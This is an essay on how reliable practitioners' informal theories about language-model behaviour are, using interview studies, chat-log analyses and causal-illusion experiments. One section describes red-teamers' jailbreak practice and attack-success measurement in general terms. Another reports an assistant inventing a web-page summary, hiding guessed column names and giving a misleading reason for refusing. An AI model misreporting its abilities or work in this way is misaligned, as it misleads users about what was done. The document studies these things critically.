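# How reliable are practitioners' folk theories about why language models behave as they do?

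## What a folk theory of a language model is, and what would make one reliable

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude around these models, and people who use the chatbots all day come up with explanations for their behavior. They might say that the company has secretly switched everyone to a weaker model, or that the chatbot tries harder if you offer it a tip. Researchers call such an explanation a folk theory, meaning an informal causal account of how a system works that people form from experience and conversation and then act on.

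In the anthropological study *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) used "folk" for theories that a social group shares and acquires from everyday life. He called them theories because they are abstract enough to apply to many situations, and because people use them to make predictions and guide their actions. He contrasted them with "institutionalized" theories, which specialists take from scientific literature or controlled experiments. Researchers studying social media later adopted the idea. In *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, DeVito (2021) notes that a folk theory can be useful without much knowledge of the mechanism, and that people can hold several that contradict one another.

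Experts have folk theories too. As Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, "folk" describes the kind of explanation, whatever the speaker's training. A researcher can hold both a technical account and an informal one. This matters for practitioners, the people whose knowledge of models comes mainly from using or probing them. They include developers who build on a model, prompt writers, heavy users, and red-teamers, who deliberately probe a model to find harmful or unwanted behavior. Some of them know a great deal about machine learning, but they can seldom see inside the particular system they are working with.

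### Kempton's thermostats

An ordinary home thermostat switches the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room reaches it. The furnace gives out heat at the same rate whatever the setting. People who understand this hold what Kempton named the feedback theory. Others hold the valve theory, in which a higher setting makes the furnace give out more heat per minute. One informant, a well-educated man whom Kempton calls Bill, compared the dial to a gas pedal and might turn it up high to warm a cold house quickly.

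Kempton interviewed 12 people in depth about heating. Two gave the full valve theory, and at least three more gave part of it. He also drew on a survey of 43 students in Massachusetts and a Welsh survey of 38 houses, where 62% of residents thought that turning the thermostat up full would warm a cold house faster. From these small samples, he made what he described as a rough estimate that between a quarter and a half of Americans used at least part of the valve theory.

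The valve theory is wrong about the furnace, but much of the advice that follows from it is good. People who believe it turn the heat up in colder weather, which is sensible in a drafty house where some rooms cool more than others. They also believe that a lower setting burns less fuel, which is true, although the real reason is that a warmer house loses more heat through its walls. The correct theory can also lead to bad advice. One woman told Kempton that her husband, reasoning from that theory, insisted that turning the heat down at night saved nothing, because the furnace would only have to warm everything up again. Still, the valve theory has drawbacks, since people who believe it fiddle with the dial constantly and waste fuel when they forget to turn it back down.

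Kempton judged each theory by how well it served the people who held it, which is different from judging its reliability. A kind of claim is reliable if claims of that kind usually prove right when somebody checks them, and both useful and sincere claims can fail that test. DeVito observes that social media users adapt their behavior, and even organize protests, based on changes they perceive, whether or not the platform has actually changed.

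### How a reply comes about

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run a very large body of text through the model and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Each adjustment lowers a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows as *p* falls, so the model incurs a large penalty for a confident wrong prediction.

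Developers then train the same weights further, first on examples of instructions paired with good answers and then with reinforcement learning, which shifts the weights toward outputs that earn a high reward score. That score is often derived from the preferences of human raters. Lin explains that the reward changes the same weights that encode the model's knowledge and skills, so many people are wrong to picture this later training as a filter on top of a neutral core. Users don't see the training text, the raters' choices or the reward. After training, the weights stay fixed during ordinary use, so a model does not learn from a chat as a person would, even if the product stores notes about the user and feeds them back in later.

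The system prompt is a set of instructions from the developer that comes before the user's first message and that the user normally cannot see. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, publishes some of its system prompts. According to its *System prompts* page, the company revises them periodically, and for current models it publishes only one version, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. The programmer Simon Willison noted in April 2026 that the published text also omits the tool descriptions that the model receives.

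The harness is the software around a model that manages its instructions, memory, tools and settings. It controls how much of the earlier conversation goes back to the model at each turn, and often how much the model reasons before it answers. Differences in default settings are easy to miss. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns developers that Claude Opus 5.5 runs at medium effort by default, while Fable 5.2 runs at high. Someone who switches from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 without setting the effort level changes both the model and the effort, and may well credit the new model with an effect of the extra effort. The reasoning itself is mostly hidden. With Claude Opus 5, Anthropic leaves it out of the response by default, though developers can request a summary.

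In the last step, the software around the model randomly picks one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose the candidates are "yes" at 60%, "no" at 30% and "perhaps" at 10%. A setting called temperature changes these probabilities. The software raises each one to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At *T* = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At *T* = 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at *T* = 2 about 47%, 33% and 19%. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, though some variation remains even at a setting of zero. Each token becomes part of the input to the next step, so one unusual pick early on can change the whole answer.

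A user sees one sampled response but not how probable it was. Developers are often no better off. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, they must remove temperature settings and requests for token probabilities when the model's reasoning is on, and Anthropic likewise tells them to leave temperature out of requests to Fable 5.2.

Sarkar (2024) argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that when a model is asked why it answered as it did, its reply is simply more generated text and does not accurately reflect the process behind the first answer. OpenAI nonetheless recommends that when GPT-6 Astra stops in the middle of a task, developers ask it to name the instruction file responsible and quote the relevant line. This advice is sound up to a point, since anyone can open the file and check whether the line is there. To find out whether the line caused the pause, developers would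 have to delete it and run the task again.

### Three claims in one complaint

A familiar sort of complaint, "It has become lazy because they are saving money; telling it to work hard fixes it," contains three claims. The first is a detection claim, that behavior has changed or shows a pattern (the model has become lazy). The second is an attribution claim, about what caused the behavior (saving money). The third is an intervention claim, that doing something changes the output (telling the model to work hard fixes it). Climate scientists routinely separate detection from attribution. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) defined detection as showing that the climate has changed in some defined statistical sense, without giving a reason for the change.

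Any one of the three claims can be true while the other two are false:

- Only the detection claim is true if a bug in the harness has started to discard the model's earlier reasoning. Answers really have got worse, but nobody was trying to save money, and no amount of encouragement will bring the lost text back.
- Only the attribution claim is true if the company capped the model's effort at launch to cut costs. The answers are short for exactly the reason the user suspects. But they were always short, the user has only now noticed, and an appeal to work hard does not lift the cap.
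- Only the intervention claim is true if the model is the same as ever and the company is not economizing, but "work hard" produces fuller answers, as it would have done last month.

Many users made a similar complaint in late 2023, when they decided that GPT-4, then the model behind ChatGPT, had become lazy. In posts reprinted by Search Engine Roundtable, OpenAI said that it had not updated the model since November 11 and had not intended any such change, but that model behavior could be unpredictable and perhaps only a subset of prompts had got worse. This left the detection claim open. Because the statement about updates covered only the model, it also did not settle whether something else, such as the system prompt, had changed.

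Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported a rival explanation from users, some of whom wondered whether the model had learned from human writing that people slow down in December. One developer found that answers were 5% shorter when the prompt gave the date as December rather than May. Even if that result is solid, it supports only an intervention claim, that changing the date in the prompt changes the length of the answer. It does not establish that the date caused the behavior users complained about, and a 5% difference in length looks small beside reports of the model refusing to finish tasks.

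### What would settle each claim

A detection claim calls for repeated measurement. Someone has to run a fixed set of prompts many times, run it again later with the same settings, score both batches by the same rule, and check that they differ by more than two batches from the same week would. The first batch is usually missing, because few people save one before they have something to complain about. Developers can struggle to verify these claims too. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, Anthropic admits that it had trouble at first telling justified complaints about its coding product apart from normal variation in user feedback.

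Attributing a change in behavior to a cause requires knowing what changed and running an ablation, which means removing one component to see what difference it made. In the same investigation, Anthropic removed lines from its system prompt to measure the effect of each. An instruction to keep answers short had lowered performance by 3% on one evaluation, a drop that several weeks of earlier testing on a narrower set of tasks had missed. An outsider who cannot see the prompt cannot run this test. The explanation "because they are saving money" also includes a motive, which needs separate evidence, such as internal records or the company's word, because an ablation can identify the line responsible without showing why anyone wrote it.

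Intervention claims are the easiest for an outsider to check. To test whether telling a model to "work hard" helps, an outsider can add those words to a random selection of prompts and have someone who doesn't know which prompts included them grade the answers. The difference between the two success rates estimates the effect of the phrase. Random assignment matters because people usually try such a phrase after a bad answer, and a second try will often look better than an unusually bad first one whatever they type. The test doesn't require access to the weights or the system prompt, but it also doesn't show why a phrase works, and the reason may have nothing to do with effort.

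### How far a true claim reaches

Even a well-tested claim holds only over some range of models, tasks and settings, which is its scope. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* tells developers to treat any technique that names a model as measured on that model, and to test it before applying it to another. For example, developers used to write lines such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" because older models used their tools too little, and the same lines can make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use tools too often. An instruction to answer directly without reasoning first usually works on Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic found that such an instruction did not stop its successor, Fable 5.2, from reasoning first when effort was set to medium or above.

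In both cases, the same theory could have been right about the first model and wrong about the second. Practitioners also get no warning when a theory stops being true. DeVito makes this point about social platforms, which change often and give users few cues about when or how they have changed. Language models can also change a lot between generations. In July 2026 Anthropic reported, in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, that it had cut more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Some of the deleted lines may well have helped an earlier model, and a developer who learned from them then would have had good evidence for advice that no longer makes a measurable difference.

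## What red-teamers and heavy users believe, from interviews and chat logs

Within hours of each big chatbot release in late 2022, people were posting screenshots of replies that broke the chatbot's own rules. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 of these people in December 2022 and January 2023. They approached the most active people in the online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. Participants worked for employers including Microsoft, a cannabis farm and Google, in jobs ranging from research scientist to game designer. The interviewers also asked them to share their screens and talk through a live attempt.

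The study uses grounded theory, a method in which researchers build their categories from what people tell them rather than starting from a hypothesis. This method is good for finding out which beliefs exist but poor for showing how common they are, so Inie and colleagues mostly avoid giving numbers. They use "most" for more than 14 people and "many" for 7 to 13.

### Fortresses, cakes and potions

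Participants did not agree on a name for what they were doing. Six called it prompt engineering and four called it red-teaming, while others suggested alchemy, scrying and spellcasting. One participant objected to the word "toolbox" because people usually know what a tool does. He preferred to think of a pile of powders and potions with unknown contents, and said that calling it all magic helped him stay honest about how little he understood. Someone with this attitude makes intervention claims (this prompt gets that result) but avoids attribution claims.

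Many of the participants' metaphors contain a theory of why models behave as they do. The most common was a fortress, where an attacker has to get past walls and guards or find a back door. The next most common was an object that one can push into a corner. Others talked about steering a vehicle, or about ethics as a layer in a cake.

Describing a model as a fortress implies that safety training is a filter, blocking answers the underlying model would otherwise have given. Lin rejects this view. One participant started to describe an ethics layer on top of the model, then corrected himself and said that the developers had baked the ethics in, which is nearer the truth.

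But the fortress picture is sometimes right. Lin gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone can download. In DeepSeek's official app, some refusals on political topics come from the weights and others come from separate filters that monitor prompts and replies on the company's servers. Outsiders can run the model without those filters and see which refusals remain. They can't do that with a closed model, so a red-teamer who gets past a refusal there learns that it was avoidable, but not whether it came from the weights or a filter.

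### Trial and error

Outside the professional teams, most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. The goal or the model was usually new each time, and they stopped when the output was good enough. Most kept no organized record of their prompts or results, although many felt they should. One participant, however, scored models in a spreadsheet.

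This way of working is fine for finding a prompt that succeeds, but it shows little about why it succeeded. Suppose nine wordings fail and the tenth works. The user credits the tenth wording, but replies vary by chance, and the first might also have worked on a second try. A user who already has what they wanted has little reason to check. One participant explained a success by saying, "Maybe it's reverse psychology. Anyway, it seems to have worked."

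Some participants were aware of the problem. One complained about people who generate 100 replies to a single prompt, get 12 toxic ones and announce that the model is 12% toxic, when they have measured the rate for only that prompt. Others ran a model with a system prompt they had written themselves, so they knew exactly what it contained and could tell whether an attack had really succeeded. They could also change the instructions and see how much each one affected the output, which is close to an ablation.

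Red-teaming has since become more like measurement, at least among researchers. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful output. All had a background in computer science and 15 were PhD students. Twenty saw red-teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, and cared about how much of it they covered and about the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work. The other two saw it as detecting inappropriate content.

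A success rate over hundreds of prompts is much better evidence than one screenshot, but the participants were often unsure what to count as a success. An attack might work on one model and fail on another, or work once and never again, and a single reply could begin with a refusal and then give a harmful answer. One participant found that a popular dataset of more than 100 harmful actions consisted mostly of rewordings of the same few, so a high success rate on it represents fewer kinds of harm than the number of prompts suggests. People who reused a dataset also adopted its definition of harm and rarely questioned it, although one removed 100 prompts about copyright because he disagreed with their labels.

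Alvarado Garcia and colleagues propose that people's academic training shaped how they saw red-teaming. They link the search view to reinforcement learning and the detection view to natural language processing. But 14 participants described themselves as specialists in language models or language processing, and only two took the detection view, so the explanation doesn't fit the sample well.

Software developers who write prompts into their products also work by experiment. Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts Are Programs Too!*, interviewed 20 of them and concluded that writing such prompts is different enough from ordinary programming to be a separate activity. The obstacles developers face include working out best practices and coping with changing measures of quality, according to *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025).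 If the measure changes between two versions of a prompt, a developer can't easily tell whether the new version is better.

### Forum posts and group chats

Red-teamers pick up many of their ideas from one another. One participant in Inie and colleagues' study guessed that the active community was about a dozen people on Twitter, who borrowed each other's ideas in group chats and played with them like improv actors. Others used Reddit, Discord and Slack. Even a professional team that had started from an academic framework ended up doing what Twitter users had been doing for months, according to one member.

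Most of this shared knowledge circulated as screenshots. A screenshot of a successful attack leaves out the failed attempts before it, and people have a reason to post the surprising ones because, as many participants mentioned, a good post brings attention. Agreement within such a small group is also weak evidence, since ten people who believe that a phrase works may all be relying on the same post.

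Sharing can also correct beliefs. One interviewee had recently seen a well-known prompt writer, Riley Goodside, point out that a classic type of attack didn't seem to work at all on Anthropic's model. Developers read the posts too and fix the weaknesses they reveal. Participants saw attacks stop working from one week to the next during the study, so a tip may be out of date by the time it has spread.

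### Treating the model as a person

One experienced prompt writer told Inie and colleagues that he wrote as if for a diligent person with a high school education who was not allowed to ask questions. He used formal language and checked his spelling, and was sure this made a difference. He also reasoned, without likening the model to a person, that badly written questions on the internet tend to attract bad answers and that a model trained on that text would continue the pattern. Both theories lead to the same advice, so a trial comparing neat prompts with sloppy ones could show whether the advice works but not which theory is right.

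People reason this way about image generators too. Di Lodovico and colleagues (2025), in *How do people develop folk theories of Generative AI Text-to-Image Models?*, asked 20 people to explain pictures made by Stable Diffusion. The explanations varied widely, and some attributed "mental states" to the model. Some of the reasoning was inductive, working from particular outputs to a general idea, and some was deductive, applying a general idea to the outputs.

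Experience seems to change how people explain odd behavior. In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) studied reactions to nonsensical replies, which could make a polite assistant seem "alien" or even hostile. According to a summary of the study in *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people with a computer science background or a lot of practice took a strange reply for an error and carried on, while novices saw the model acting on its own. The experienced users' explanation is safer, but calling a reply an error does not identify what went wrong.

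Heavy users don't settle on one view either. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate student workers, 35 of whom used language models. When a model failed, the students found a workaround and persuaded themselves to keep using it, then reconsidered at the next failure. They alternated between treating the model as a tool and as something like a person. Viana and colleagues cite earlier research in which people more readily forgave a system they saw as a social being capable of mistakes. That kind of forgiveness protects a user's theory, because the user excuses a failure that should count against it as a one-time lapse.

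ChatGPT's apologies may have a similar effect. Ammari and colleagues analyzed 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates and found that an apology from ChatGPT was the strongest positive predictor of a student using it more afterwards. This is a correlation in a small group, and students who point out mistakes may be keener to begin with. An apology, like a model's other accounts of itself, is not evidence of what caused the mistake.

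People who share a detection claim can still disagree about the attribution, or who is behind what they noticed. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 participants pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral, in 11 scenarios. Participants readily spotted faked authority and intrusive questions, but they often accepted flattery as normal chatbot behavior. They variously blamed the company, the model and the user for the manipulation.

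### Technical half-knowledge

Technical vocabulary is another source of theories. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, ran focus groups with laypeople and found that they built theories from their interpretations of terms such as "machine learning", their own experience with chatbots, and comparisons with familiar objects. These theories shaped how they used the chatbots. The term "machine learning" could mislead people because it sounds like something that happens during a conversation.

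Experts supply many of the phrases in these folk theories. "Stochastic parrots" was originally shorthand for a critique of very large models that covered the origins of their training data and the harm their text could do. According to Lin, a phrase like this becomes a folk theory when people drop the original argument and treat the phrase as a complete account of what models are. Lin sorts such theories into six misconceptions, each of which contains some truth. Two of them come in a pair of opposite versions.

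| Misconception | What is true in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete | Developers first train them to predict the next token | Further training and tools change what the whole system can do |
| Models produce the average of the internet | Pretraining fits the model to patterns in a huge body of text | Bland answers owe a lot to prompts, settings and later training |
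| Models just repeat their training text | They do sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
| A chatbot remembers everything about its user, or nothing | The weights stay fixed and the conversation has limited room | The product may store notes and feed them back in |
| Safety training is a removable filter | Some products do have separate filters | The training changes the model's own weights |
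| Models think like people, or understand nothing | They do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Skill is not evidence of beliefs or desires, and it is real without them |

Lin uses GeneGPT to show what the autocomplete theory leaves out. The system gave an existing language model access to online genetics databases. Although the model still predicted tokens, the system scored 0.83 on a genetics test on which models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44.

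These misconceptions are mostly about what a model is, but they influence how people explain particular replies. Someone who thinks models produce the average of the internet will blame a dull answer on the training data, and may never try a different prompt. Lin's paper is conceptual, and it doesn't count how many people hold each belief or test how often the belief misleads them.

### Asking for things the assistant cannot do

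Chat logs show what people did, while interviews depend on what they choose to say about themselves. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) searched 11,429 conversations involving Python from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 between anonymous users and a free assistant that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Language models flagged possible misconceptions, and at least one researcher read each flagged conversation.

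The assistant's configuration is public, so the researchers knew it could not open web pages, run code, produce images or remember earlier conversations. In 450 conversations, the user's prompt assumed at least one ability of this kind. Most often, in 221 conversations, the user assumed the assistant could read a web page. In another 85 the user treated it as a calculator, in 84 the user asked it to run a program, and in 62 the user wanted a picture or other non-text output. These counts are minimums because the automatic search will have missed some cases.

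The assistant often didn't clearly tell users that it couldn't do what they asked. O'Brien and colleagues found an explicit statement such as "I cannot" in only 138 of the 450 conversations (30.7%), though their search would have missed vaguer admissions. The rate was 62.9% when people asked for pictures and the like, but 25.3% when they expected the assistant to read a web page. Sometimes the assistant offered a Python script instead, answered with a caveat, or responded as if it had done the job. One user who shared a link to documentation got a list of "key points from the linked website" that described a different method from the one on the page.

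The assistant's replies could also mislead users about why a request failed. One user asked for a program to analyze a weather dataset, giving only a link. The assistant made up some of the column names. When the program crashed, it told the user to check that those columns existed, without mentioning that it had guessed them. In another conversation, the assistant refused to write a program for collecting data from a website, saying this was unethical and against OpenAI's policies. It did not mention that it had no access to the internet.

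Some of these expectations recurred more than others. O'Brien and colleagues used internet addresses as a rough stand-in for individual users. People at 144 addresses expected the assistant to read a web page, and at 26 of those addresses the expectation appeared in more than one conversation. Requests for pictures and other non-text output came from 62 addresses, but never in more than one conversation from the same address. Users may have noticed a missing picture more easily than an invented summary, which looks much like a real one. But people who failed to get a picture may also have given up on the assistant and disappeared from the logs without changing their minds.

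Correct answers can also lead people to keep believing a wrong theory. The assistant could often give the right answer to a short sum, or the right output for a textbook program, without calculating or running anything. A user who thought it worked like a calculator would have seen that theory confirmed until the numbers got bigger. Kempton's valve theory survived for a similar reason, since people who followed it made good decisions in everyday conditions.

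Whether a user's expectation is a misconception depends on the product. In 2023, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users a tool for running Python, while the WildChat assistant, which used models from the same company, had no such tool. Someone who switched between them would have seen a similar chat window and had no easy way of knowing which one could run code.

### Why these studies cannot say how often people are right

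Almost none of the interview studies check whether the beliefs they record are true. Inie and colleagues say they wanted to discover and map ideas, and left testing to later research. The samples are also unusual. Red-teamers who post in public are likely to have successes to talk about, and only four of the 12 women and other non-male practitioners whom Inie and colleagues approached agreed to an interview.

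O'Brien and colleagues came closest to checking, because they could compare a user's assumption with the assistant's actual abilities. They still could not see what the user believed. A person who pastes in a link may expect the assistant to open it, or may just be curious what will happen. The researchers gave up classifying requests to say whether a program "works" because they could not agree on what users had in mind. They had also hoped to find people who were surprised to get different answers to the same prompt, but few users in their first sample of 500 conversations had repeated a prompt.

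The interview and chat-log studies did not assess users' theories about why a model gave a particular reply, and a chat log could rarely have shown whether a theory was right. One prompt writer was sure that good spelling mattered. He may well have been right, but his interview could not confirm it.

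## Laboratory experiments on seeing causes in noise

Psychologists can test people's causal beliefs by setting up situations in which the supposed cause has no effect. Anyone who reports an effect is mistaken, and the experimenter can change the conditions to find out what makes the mistake more common.

### Drawings, inkblots and the weather

In the 1960s, many clinical psychologists used the Draw-a-Person test, in which a patient draws a human figure and the psychologist looks for signs of particular problems. Research gave these signs little support, but clinicians said they kept seeing them in their own patients. The reference entry *Illusory Correlation* (2021) describes how Loren and Jean Chapman (1967) investigated why. They asked clinicians which features of a drawing went with which symptoms, and one common answer was that suspicious patients drew unusual eyes. The Chapmans then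 showed drawings to students who had never used the test and told them each artist's supposed symptoms, which were paired with the drawings so that no feature went with any symptom. The students still reported many of the same links as the clinicians, including the one between suspicion and eyes.

Psychologists call this an illusory correlation, which means seeing an association between two things that are unrelated, or less related than people believe. The students could not have learned the link from the drawings, so they must have already had it in mind. People connect eyes with suspicion in everyday speech, and clinicians share that association. Red-teamers who swap ideas in a group chat will tend to agree, but people who have never met can also arrive at the same wrong theory because it sounds right to all of them.

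A plausible theory can also keep people from seeing a real pattern. In 1969 the Chapmans studied the Rorschach inkblot answers that clinicians took as signs of homosexuality, which psychiatry then classified as a disorder. Research had supported a couple of signs, but these had no obvious connection with homosexuality and clinicians rarely mentioned them. Students who looked through invented cases picked out the popular but worthless signs, and they still did so when the Chapmans arranged the cases so that the signs supported by research went with the label of homosexuality.

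King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, found much the same with handwriting. They randomly paired handwriting samples with invented personality profiles and showed them to people who knew nothing about graphology, the practice of reading character from handwriting. People tended to see a link between handwriting and personality when the words describing them had similar meanings.

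Some prompting advice sounds right in this way. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot assistant in a web browser. One participant had learned from social media to tell a chatbot to assume it was an expert on a subject before asking it to read a paper. The word "expert" seems like it should produce expert answers, so a user will easily notice the good answers that follow. The advice may be right, but the user would probably have believed it even if it were wrong.

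Such findings are hard to apply outside the laboratory, as beliefs about the weather and joint pain show. In *On the belief that arthritis pain is related to the weather*, Redelmeier and Tversky (1996) followed 18 patients for more than a year and found no statistically significant association between each patient's pain and the weather they blamed for it. They also showed pairs of unrelated random sequences to 97 college students, who tended to see correlations in them. Redelmeier later told PBS that people "seize on times that support their ideas" and neglect the rest.

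The test with the students shows that people can see a link where there is none, but not that the patients had done so, and 18 patients are too few to rule out a weak effect. Smyth, Weisberg and colleagues (1999), in *Rheumatoid arthritis patients show weather sensitivity in daily life*, did find a link between weather and pain, but judged it too small to be clinically significant. Jena, Olenski and colleagues (2017), in *Association between rainfall and diagnoses of joint or back pain*, examined 11.7 million medical visits by 1.55 million older Americans. Harvard Health's *Does weather affect arthritis pain?* reports that they found no connection with rain. But they counted visits to a doctor, and a patient whose knee aches a little more on a wet day may well stay at home. Patients have probably overestimated the effect of the weather, but these studies don't prove that it has none.

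### Pigeons, levers and points

People sometimes keep repeating an action because it once seemed to work, and the psychologist B. F. Skinner thought he had found the same habit in pigeons. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), he put hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock brought food within reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed a ritual clear enough for two observers to agree on every instance. One kept turning counterclockwise, and another repeatedly thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage.

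Skinner argued that a bird tends to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when food arrived. It is then more likely to be doing the same thing when food next comes, which strengthens the habit. This is superstitious conditioning, or repeating an action because rewards happened to follow it, although the action did not produce them. One bird learned to hop from its right foot to its left. After Skinner turned off the clock that timed the food, the bird made more than 10,000 hops before it almost stopped. He compared the birds to card players with rituals for changing their luck, who need only a few lucky coincidences to keep up the rituals through many failures.

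Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure with four pigeons and recorded in much more detail what each did between feedings. Just after eating, when no more food was due, the birds turned in circles, flapped their wings or did other things that varied from bird to bird. As the next feeding approached, all four eventually pecked at the wall around the food opening. Three of them had spent the early sessions mostly with their heads in the opening, so they were most often doing this when food arrived. On Skinner's account, that habit should have grown stronger, but it disappeared abruptly and pecking replaced it.

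Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that pigeons peck when they expect food because pecking is how they eat. They acknowledged that this did not explain everything, since other laboratories had seen different rituals last for long periods. Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, used Skinner's timings and saw no pecking at the wall. Their first four birds bobbed their heads, stepped from side to side and bumped against the wall that held the food. Accidental rewards should have given each bird a different habit, but all four did nearly the same thing. Timberlake and Lucas argued that the behavior came from how pigeons naturally look for food. When they moved the food to the middle of the floor, the birds circled it instead.

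In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's excerpt from *Upon Further Reflection*, Skinner insists that he had repeated the demonstration many times and that the form of the ritual was unpredictable. Ono (1990), in *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans*, doubts that the later work replicates Skinner's, because it concentrates on how birds behave once their behavior has stabilized. That objection is weaker against Timberlake and Lucas, whose birds showed the common pattern within the first two sessions.

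Under the reinterpretation, accidental reward is no longer the main explanation for what pigeons do, but the birds still kept up energetic routines that had no effect on the food. The reinterpretation also doesn't affect the evidence from people, who do not share pigeons' feeding habits. In an experiment by Ono (1987), 20 students sat in front of three levers and a counter that added points regardless of what they did. Many developed odd ways of pulling the levers, although few kept these up for long. One student received points after a series of increasingly unusual actions and ended up jumping to touch the ceiling with her slipper.

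People can also put their superstitions into words. In *Intermittent consequences and problem solving*, Heltzer and Vyse (1994) asked 24 students to work out how to earn points by moving a circle across a five-by-five grid on a computer screen. One key moved the circle down and another right. All 70 routes from the top left corner to the bottom right were correct. Eight students got a point for every correct route, eight for every second one, and eight for a random half.

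Heltzer and Vyse then asked everyone what they had to do to earn points. Some students described rules that did not exist, such as having to pass through particular squares. One of the students rewarded every time did so, compared with two of those rewarded every second time and six of the eight rewarded at random. The last two groups earned about the same number of points, so the false rules seem to come from the unpredictability of the rewards, not their scarcity. People using a language model that gives a good answer on one try and a bad one on the next are in a similar position to the students rewarded at random.

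The two students in the random group who did not invent a rule were also the two who had most often repeated a single route. They could see that the points came and went even when their route stayed the same. A user can make the same check by sending a model the same prompt several times.

Heltzer and Vyse also describe an experiment by Schwartz (1982), in which any of 70 sequences of key presses could earn a reward. Students settled on one sequence, and most said afterwards that it was the only one that worked. A developer whose long prompt works well could easily make the same mistake and assume that every line in it is necessary.

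### Counting the prompts without the phrase

Researchers usually measure the relationship between a supposed cause and an outcome by its contingency, or ΔP. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* defines this as the probability of the outcome when the cause is present minus its probability when the cause is absent:

ΔP = P(outcome | cause present) − P(outcome | cause absent)

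If ΔP is 1, the outcome always happens with the cause and never without it. If it is 0, the outcome is equally likely either way. If it is negative, the outcome is less common when the cause is present.

Suppose a user adds a pet phrase to 80 of 100 prompts, and 75% of the prompts succeed with or without it.

| | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the phrase | 60 | 20 | 75% |
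| Without the phrase | 15 | 5 | 75% |

ΔP is 60/80 − 15/20 = 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, so the phrase makes no difference. But the user has 60 memories of adding it and getting a good answer, and the five failures without it also seem to count in its favor. Even someone who tallied every case would count 65 that appear to support the phrase and 35 that appear to contradict it. The correct method is to compare the two success rates, which requires paying as much attention to the 20 prompts without the phrase as to the 80 with it.

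ΔP measures association, so a confound can distort it. A user who saves the phrase for difficult tasks might find that prompts with it fail more often, even if the phrase helps. The user in the example added the phrase without regard to difficulty.

Jenkins and Ward (1965) were among the first to show that people do not judge contingency this way. Their participants chose between two buttons, saw whether they had scored, and rated how much control they had. The ratings depended on how often they scored and had little to do with the actual contingency. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* describes a later version by Alloy and Abramson, in which people chose whether to press a button and then saw whether a green light came on. When the button had no effect, people thought they had more control if the light came on often than if it came on rarely.

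Helena Matute, Fernando Blanco and their colleagues have since studied this illusion of causality in many experiments. In their usual task, participants see a series of patients with a fictitious disease, learn whether each one took a fictitious medicine and whether each one recovered, and then rate how well the medicine works. *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion* gives the everyday example of a bogus medicine taken for a symptom that often goes away by itself.

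The illusion is stronger when the outcome or the supposed cause is frequent, because the two then coincide more often. In the example above, ΔP is 0 and the user sees the phrase and a success together 60 times. ΔP would still be 0 if either were less frequent. If the phrase appeared in only 20 prompts, they would occur together 15 times. If the phrase appeared in 80 prompts but the model succeeded only a quarter of the time, the user would see 20 successes and 60 failures with the phrase, and would probably abandon it.

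Good models therefore make the problem worse. If the model succeeds 95% of the time, 76 of the 80 prompts with the phrase succeed, as do 19 of the 20 without it. The phrase seems to work almost every time, and there are hardly any failures to learn from.

Users who believe in a phrase make the problem worse by rarely leaving it out. Someone who adds it to all 100 prompts has no success rate without it, so they cannot calculate ΔP. In an experiment by Matute (1996), people who were trying to stop an unpleasant noise acted at nearly every opportunity and came to believe, wrongly, that they controlled it. Others, whom Matute had told to behave like scientists and act only about half the time, noticed that the noise also stopped when they did nothing. A developer who wants a working program by the end of the day is much more like the first group.

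### How strong the illusion is, and what reduces it

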